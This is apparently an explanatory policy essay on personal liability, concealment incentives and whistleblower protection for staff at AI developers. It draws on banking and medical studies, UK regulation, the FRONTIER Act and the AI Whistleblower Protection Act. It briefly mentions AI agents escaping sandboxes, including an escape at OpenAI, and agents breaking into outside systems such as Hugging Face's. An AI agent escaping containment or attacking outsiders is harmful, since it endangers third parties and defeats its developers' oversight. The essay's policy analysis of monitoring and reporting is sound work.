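Individual cases cannot show whether personal exposure changes how everyone else behaves. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880, who could lose their own money if their bank failed. Otherwise similar managers had different amounts to lose, depending partly on when they had married.

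Under the older law, a husband took control of most of the property his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could seize it. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Suppose a banker had $10,000 and his wife brought another $10,000. Creditors could pursue all $20,000 if the couple married before the change, but only the banker's $10,000 if they married after it.

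Banks with managers who had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, delayed admitting losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits during the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the managers whose exposure had fallen most, so some other difference between older and younger couples is less likely to explain the result. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that limiting managers' liability had increased investment in the surrounding counties.

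This is the best available evidence that personal exposure can make managers more careful. Waikar (2018), in a Stanford article on the study, concludes that banks are better off when managers are liable for bad investments. The conclusion applies less clearly to AI. A New England banker's liability depended on the bank's debts, and creditors did not have to prove that he had been careless. Few AI proposals would go that far against an individual. The bankers also understood their main risk, because lenders had centuries of experience with borrowers who could not repay.

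The possible loss was also large compared with the banker's wealth and not negligible compared with the bank's debts. An AI manager's wealth would be tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe, so a similar incentive would have to come from a penalty that nobody else can bear for the manager, such as an industry ban.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Personal liability can also lead to wasted effort. Critics call it defensive medicine when doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The practice is hard to measure because doctors who fear lawsuits may differ from other doctors in many ways, and so may their patients.

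*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used American military health care to test whether the threat of lawsuits changes how doctors treat patients. Active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their family members could. At a civilian hospital, everyone could sue. When the military closed a hospital on a base, many patients had to go to civilian hospitals, where active-duty patients gained the right to sue that their families had always had. If doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits, the care of active-duty patients should then become more intensive relative to their families' care.

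Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they call the evidence suggestive. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, they said that much of the effect seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests and that the overall impact on American health spending was limited.

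The study probably understates the effect of personal liability. Under federal law, people who sue over care at a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor, so a doctor there mainly risks an internal review and a damaged record. Civilian doctors can be sued, but insurance usually pays. Neither group faces prison for an ordinary mistake, and a criminal penalty might produce much more defensive behaviour than the 5% rise in spending reflects.

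People in both studies became more cautious when they had more to lose. This helped when bankers avoided reckless loans, but apparently achieved nothing when doctors ordered extra tests. The value of personal liability therefore depends on whether the precautions it encourages work. For AI developers, sealing a test environment and monitoring the agents inside it serve a clear purpose. Many weak evaluations, however, might protect the person who commissioned them without making the model any safer.

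### The British regime after ten years

Britain's system for senior managers has operated since 2016, and its record is harder to interpret than either study. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that in April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other individuals. Few cases have ended in a published penalty, as Abarca's did. The small number of fines could mean that managers behave better, or that regulators struggle to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

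Official evaluations have mostly relied on asking people in the industry. The FCA's 2019 review of the regime in banking found that senior managers generally understood their own responsibilities, but many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business. In the PRA's evaluation of December 2020, more than nine in ten of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Their answers are less convincing because the PRA supervises them. Neither evaluation compared firms under the regime with similar firms outside it, and other reforms after the financial crisis could also have made bankers more careful.

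In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed changes intended to halve the administrative burden. Firms would have more time to replace a senior manager who left unexpectedly, and would no longer have to certify some people twice for overlapping roles. The regulators planned to complete their own changes by mid-2026. The Treasury's larger proposals, which require legislation, would reduce the number of posts that need a regulator's prior approval and remove the annual certification of less senior staff from the statute, so that the regulators could design a lighter requirement.

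Ministers did not propose to abandon individual accountability. They complained mainly about forms, approvals and repeated checks, which are expensive across tens of thousands of firms. A regulator overseeing half a dozen AI developers could approve perhaps ten managers at each without much delay. The reforms are more discouraging for anyone who would apply the British model to ordinary engineers, because they would be covered by annual certification, which the government wants to remove from the law.

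### Care, records and refusal at AI developers

The evidence from the bankers and the TSB case supports holding managers responsible for specific hazards they can control. It gives less support to making them liable for whatever a model does, since managers may respond to unpredictable risks mainly by trying to look careful.

Holding individuals to account is likely to improve records. The case against Abarca depended on comparing what SABIS had written with what anyone had verified. After reading the PRA's notice, a sensible technology chief would attach the supplier's letter, list the unfinished tests and ask who had checked each claim. Managers at an AI company could do the same before a test of hacking agents. A regulator should ask them for facts that a colleague can check against the logs, such as "Monitoring covered every agent in yesterday's trial run." Managers can keep producing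 statements of intention, such as "We expect monitoring to be ready", without learning anything.

There is less evidence on whether liability helps people refuse unsafe orders, as Sharma expects a licence to do. Sullivan told the court that he now advised other security chiefs to demand transparency from their companies and quit if nobody listened. He also admitted that he had more influence at Uber than most security executives have, and had failed to use it. Someone with less influence might only be able to obey or leave. None of the studies described here measured how often exposure to liability leads a company to change a dangerous plan.

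### Defensive work, departures and lawyers

AI staff might become defensive in a way that doctors rarely do, by avoiding dangerous tests altogether. A manager who could be punished for an escape like the one at OpenAI would be safest from punishment if nobody ran such tests, but the company would then know less about its models. The law should therefore require the tests as well as the precautions around them, so that managers cannot avoid responsibility by not running them. Commercial pressure would limit other kinds of defensive work. Executives will resist an extra month of AI evaluation because it delays a release, whereas an extra test in a hospital often brings in revenue.

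Fear of liability could also drive cautious people away from the posts that most need them. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, 70% of security leaders said that stories of colleagues facing personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role. The survey measured attitudes, not resignations, and BlackFog has an interest in the subject because it sells security products. Stronger evidence comes from India, which increased the liability of independent directors in 2013. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that personal liability deterred people from serving on boards.

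The people who leave first may well be those who take the danger most seriously, because someone who thinks an accident is impossible has no reason to refuse the job of preventing one. Higher pay could attract replacements, but they might be overconfident. The safer approach is to make those who set budgets and deadlines liable, and to protect safety staff who recorded their objections. In the two cybersecurity cases, American authorities instead pursued Sullivan and Brown, who ran security, and did not charge the chief executives above them.

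Personal liability could lead lawyers to take over decisions that engineers now make. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often directed the technical investigation and discouraged written findings that could be used in later lawsuits. This could make it harder for the company's engineers to learn what had gone wrong. These practices grew mainly from lawsuits against companies, but a manager who feared prosecution would have an even stronger reason to put a lawyer in charge. Legal training does not guarantee better conduct. Sullivan was also Uber's deputy general counsel, and a lawyer on his team helped him draft the agreement with the hackers.

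None of this evidence comes from AI staff, and no published study appears to have measured how engineers or managers at frontier developers respond to personal liability. They may respond differently from bank managers and doctors, because many hold shares worth far more than their salaries, rival companies compete to hire them, and some joined because they were worried about the technology. Researchers could start by asking them which jobs they would refuse if the holder had to answer personally for a test, and whether the power to stop that test would change their minds. If a country then introduced personal duties, its regulator could track who left the affected posts, how long the posts stayed empty and how often their holders delayed a run.

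## How the threat of punishment affects reporting

Punishing one company for an accident gives others a reason to take care, but also a reason to keep quiet about their own accidents, which prevents anyone else from learning from those accidents. This conflict is strongest for near misses, which are the easiest incidents to hide because nobody got hurt. In the United States, keeping quiet is also often legal. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) points out that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if no data leaked, no investor or consumer suffered and no industry rule applies.

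### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that no outsider knows about. Reporting it brings a certain cost, L, which includes lawyers, repairs, damages, fines and delayed releases. If the developer hides the incident, somebody uncovers it with probability q. The developer then pays L anyway, plus an extra penalty, R, for the concealment. Hiding therefore costs q(L + R) on average, and a company that cares only about money reports when

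L ≤ q(L + R), or, rearranged, R ≥ L(1 − q)/q.

If L is $20 million and q is 10%, R must be at least $20 million × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or $180 million. The table compares this with the maximum fines in current laws and the FRONTIER Act. The last column keeps L at $20 million and shows how likely discovery must be before reporting becomes cheaper.

| Law | Maximum fine for hiding one incident | Chance of discovery needed |
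|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 95% |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 87% |
| FRONTIER Act, discovery after 30 days | $30 million | 40% |
| FRONTIER Act, discovery after 180 days | $180 million | 10% |
| EU, developer with a turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 6% |

On these figures, the state fines give a company almost no additional reason to report. A court might count several violations in one cover-up, but a California court would need to count 180 to reach the required sum. The EU fine would exceed that sum for any developer with a worldwide turnover above $6 billion.

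The FRONTIER Act's daily fine gives a company that misses the deadline less reason to come forward with every day that passes. Suppose a developer has hidden an incident for 100 days and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will uncover it on day 180. Confessing now could cost $120 million: $100 million in accumulated fines plus the original $20 million. Staying silent costs 10% of $200 million, or $20 million on average. Congress could fix this by cancelling most of the accumulated fine for a company that confesses before anyone else finds out.

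### Companies that avoid looking

The calculation assumes that the company knows about the incident. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, showed that liability for employees' crimes can discourage a company from finding out about them. Spending more on detection deters some crimes, but it also makes the government more likely to learn of the rest, which increases the company's expected fines. If that increase outweighs the benefit of deterrence, the company is better off spending less on detection, and heavier fines can make the problem worse.

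The same could happen with AI agents. Imagine that a developer's agents cause ten incidents a year, each costing the company $20 million if it becomes public, and that outsiders discover one in ten. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents can expect to pay $20 million a year. Good monitoring would prevent five of the incidents and reveal the other five. If the developer reported those five honestly, it would pay $100 million plus the cost of monitoring. Even if monitoring were free, it would have to prevent nine of the ten incidents to break even. Doubling the cost of each incident would double the disadvantage of monitoring, from $80 million to $160 million. A penalty for concealment would not help either, because a developer can't conceal incidents it doesn't know about.

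The law therefore needs a separate penalty for failing to monitor. An inspector can check for monitoring without waiting for an incident, so this penalty could be much closer to the $80 million than one that depends on a 10% chance of discovery. The law should also be more lenient with a company that finds and reports its own incidents.

Arlen favours a system of this kind, which she calls a "multi-tiered corporate liability regime" in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*. Prosecutors would rely heavily on agreements to hold back charges against companies that police themselves. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, she opposes letting companies escape conviction merely because they had a good compliance programme. Her objection counts against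 Slabe's proposed offence, under which a company that took reasonable precautions would escape conviction even if it had hidden the incident.

Arlen also wants to keep corporate criminal liability. She argues in *Countering Capture* (2022) that relying on civil penalties alone would let companies use their political influence to weaken enforcement. In *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2012), she concludes that the state generally has to punish both companies and individuals to deter corporate crime effectively.

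### Reputation and staff who talk

The simple model leaves out several things that make honesty more attractive. A company that covers up an incident can lose customers and the trust of officials, and any such loss adds to R. The Federal Trade Commission could also treat concealing a weakness as deceiving consumers, and public companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Discovery is much more likely when agents attack an outsider, who may notice. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems, and Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have since identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI's agents.

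Employees may also reveal an incident. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile then falls from $180 million to about $11 million, so protecting staff who speak up can achieve as much as a very large increase in fines. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, since people who work together often share the same loyalties or fears.

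Other factors the model omits make honesty less attractive. The managers who decide whether to report may expect to collect their bonuses and leave before anyone finds out. Criminal penalties for concealment, such as Joe Sullivan's conviction, partly offset this because managers remain liable after they change jobs. Many people also obey a reporting law simply because it is the law. The model is most useful for predicting what a company will do when the law is unclear and staying silent would save a lot of money.

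### Immunity for prompt reports

Legislators can also make reporting cheaper. At a 10% chance of discovery, each dollar they cut from L lowers the required R by nine dollars. The most direct way to cut L is to give companies that report promptly immunity from fines.

In 2001, a new Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, counted 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Many concerned minor events that controllers had not previously reported, so a fairer comparison is reports of aircraft coming too close together, which rose from about 15 to between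 40 and 50.

Immunity weakens deterrence, since a company that can cancel a fine by reporting an incident has less reason to prevent it. A law can limit this effect by denying immunity for reckless conduct and for repeats of a failure the company has already reported. The American scheme for pilots similarly excludes those with a recent violation.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act printed by the U.S. House of Representatives gives no immunity to developers that report incidents. It does protect the licensed outside organisations that check developers' work, by allowing people to sue them over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. A House subcommittee has proposed some protection for people, including contractors, who report AI incidents to the Defense Department. But Brown (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, warns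 that it may be weaker than contractors hope. Under the draft, nobody who reports in good faith would face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so an official who learned of an incident from a report and then found one more document could still penalise the contractor.

Immunity can cover public fines, which go to the government, and leave victims' right to compensation intact. This is the usual answer to victims who may object that immunity would deny them redress. Victims also gain from the report itself, because people who don't know that an AI agent harmed them cannot sue. With a 10% chance of discovery, someone who lost $5 million would recover $500,000 on average, even if every discovered case succeeded. A guaranteed payment of half the loss would be worth five times as much.

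This answer also has a drawback. If $15 million of the company's $20 million is compensation, immunity from fines removes at most $5 million, so R must still be $135 million. American law on price-fixing offers a compromise. The first cartel member to confess can avoid prosecution and, under a 2004 law, pays victims their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages if it helps them with their case. An AI law could similarly protect a prompt reporter from punitive damages but not from ordinary ones.

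### Keeping the report out of court

Legislators could instead let regulators and victims pursue the company but forbid them to use its report as evidence, so they would have to prove their case from logs, emails and witnesses. A 2005 law gives American hospitals similar protection. It keeps the safety analyses they send to approved organisations out of most lawsuits but leaves patients' medical records available. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule.

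A narrow rule of this kind gives limited protection, because investigators can still use the report to find other evidence. A broad rule that also bars any evidence the report led to can make a prosecution fail. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because witnesses might have been influenced by testimony he had given Congress under immunity. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Under a broad rule, an AI developer could put its most damaging facts into a report and then argue that every later witness had read it. The hospital law suggests a workable boundary that keeps the company's explanation out of court but allows in the logs and emails it would have kept anyway.

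### Just culture

Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for a rule that lets people who make an honest mistake keep their jobs and explain what happened, while those who were reckless or hid the facts face punishment. EU aviation law adopted this rule in 2014. The law protects staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

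Just culture preserves more deterrence than blanket immunity. It would probably protect an engineer who misread an ambiguous alarm, but not an executive who ignored a clear warning that nobody was monitoring the agents. However, people must decide whether to report before they know how others will classify their conduct, and a choice that seemed ordinary at the time can look reckless after a disaster. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, therefore argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. For AI, a panel that included working engineers would probably be more trusted than a prosecutor or the company's own managers.

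A legislature could combine the three remedies. A company that promptly reported an honest mistake would not be fined for it, and the explanation in its report could not be used in court. Recklessness could still be punished if other evidence proved it, and concealment would carry a separate penalty.

### A duty or a right for engineers

Codes of ethics often require engineers to report dangers. NSPE's code says they must notify their employer, and any other appropriate authority, when someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property. Many state licensing boards have similar rules, so a licensed engineer who stays silent can lose the licence. The ACM's code also asks computing professionals to report signs of risk, and says they may have to go outside the company if its leaders do nothing, but it warns that misguided reports can do harm. The ACM's strongest sanction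 is to expel a member. Few AI engineers hold a state licence, so neither code binds most of them in practice.

A right to report, by contrast, forbids employers to retaliate against someone who reports, and punishes nobody for staying silent. A duty has one advantage over a right, which is that an engineer can tell a resentful manager that the law required the report. But without protection from retaliation, an engineer under a duty could be penalised for staying silent and dismissed for reporting. A duty that covered everyone would also punish junior staff who did not recognise what they had seen, and lead nervous ones to report everything. Legislators should therefore create the right first. They could then add a duty for the few people who approve or supervise dangerous tests, limited to events they can observe, such as an agent leaving its sandbox.

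### Whistleblower law in California and Europe

The table shows what California and the EU protect and what the main federal bill would protect. The first two columns rely on Kodama and Chen, and the third on Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center.

| | California (SB 53) | EU Whistleblowing Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
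| Who has protection | Staff in California whose job includes assessing or managing risk | Workers whose contracts fall under EU law | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
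| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers | The company or an authority, and in some cases the public | Federal officials, law enforcement, Congress, or managers |
| Status | In force | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed |

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people it covers and weakened its safeguards. The law protects reports of a danger only if the danger could reach its catastrophe threshold. Its list of recipients for protected reports also omits Cal OES, the office that runs the state's incident portal.

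An older section of California's labour code fills part of the gap by protecting every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of law to any government agency. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so this section would probably have protected any OpenAI employee in California who reported poor monitoring, if OpenAI had committed to better monitoring in its framework. Without that commitment, the employee would have needed a risk-related job and good reason to fear a catastrophe to be protected.

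The EU directive also protects reports of breaches but not of dangers that are still legal. If an employer dismisses someone who has reported a breach, the employer must prove that it had another reason. Workers can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have gone further, promising not to retaliate against anyone who reasonably warns the authorities about systemic risks, even if there was no breach. But the directive does little to protect the many frontier engineers who work in California.

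### The OpenAI exit agreements and the federal bill

A dispute at OpenAI in 2024 persuaded many people that the United States needed a new whistleblower law. The company had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo signed an open letter objecting that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

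Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the Act in mid-October, and the Act had not become law by early December 2026.

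The bill would let an employee win a retaliation case by showing that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action. This standard matters because an employer's motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. The company says her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal, and she denies the misconduct it alleged. Employees who won their cases could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements or compulsory arbitration to defeat a claim.

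Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. The most serious is that the bill covers a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. An employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial, so they would delete that condition. The bill also omits breaches of state law, although the only American laws on frontier developers are state laws.

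The bill also omits outside evaluators. It covers a developer's own employees and contractors, but not a researcher at an independent organisation who finds that the developer misreported a test. Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that such gaps matter. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company, and Congress had to amend the law.

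Gitau and colleagues also want the law to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, and to explicitly cover company shares. Double back pay would do little to compensate an engineer who loses unvested shares worth many times a year's salary. Companies that retaliate would face a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

### Anonymous channels and trade secrets

Engineers who don't trust these protections can report anonymously. Large developers in California must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the reporter every month. The European AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to use the state's portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

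Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If a report quotes a test log that only six people saw, the employer knows the source is probably one of them. Vague reports are safer for the author but much less useful. Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation lawsuit, because the employer can say it never knew who had complained. California's labour code partly addresses this by also forbidding retaliation against anyone the employer believes has reported.

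Engineers also fear lawsuits over trade secrets, because a useful report may have to describe how a model was trained or how a sandbox works. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reveals a secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. Congress could extend the 2016 law to any disclosure that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover. Disclosure to a journalist is much harder to protect, because a trade secret is no longer secret once it is published.

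### Reporting one's own mistake

The engineer who first learns of an incident is often the person who caused it. Whistleblower laws offer little help here, because they forbid punishment for the report but usually let an employer discipline someone for the mistake if it would have done so without the report. The reporting condition applies to the engineer much as it does to the company, except that L may be the loss of a career.

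A law that required engineers to confess could also conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which protects individuals from having to incriminate themselves. Companies have no such right, so the state can require a report from the company developing the AI. It can probably also require individuals to report basic facts. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names, even though this could help convict them.

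An AI law could divide the report in the same way. The engineer would have to report at once that an agent had escaped, when it escaped and which systems it had reached, because others need those facts to contain the damage. The engineer could explain why it happened later, with a promise that nobody would use the explanation against them unless they had lied. Developers should also set up alarms that automatically alert someone outside the team that ran the test, so that the first report does not depend on the person with the most to lose.
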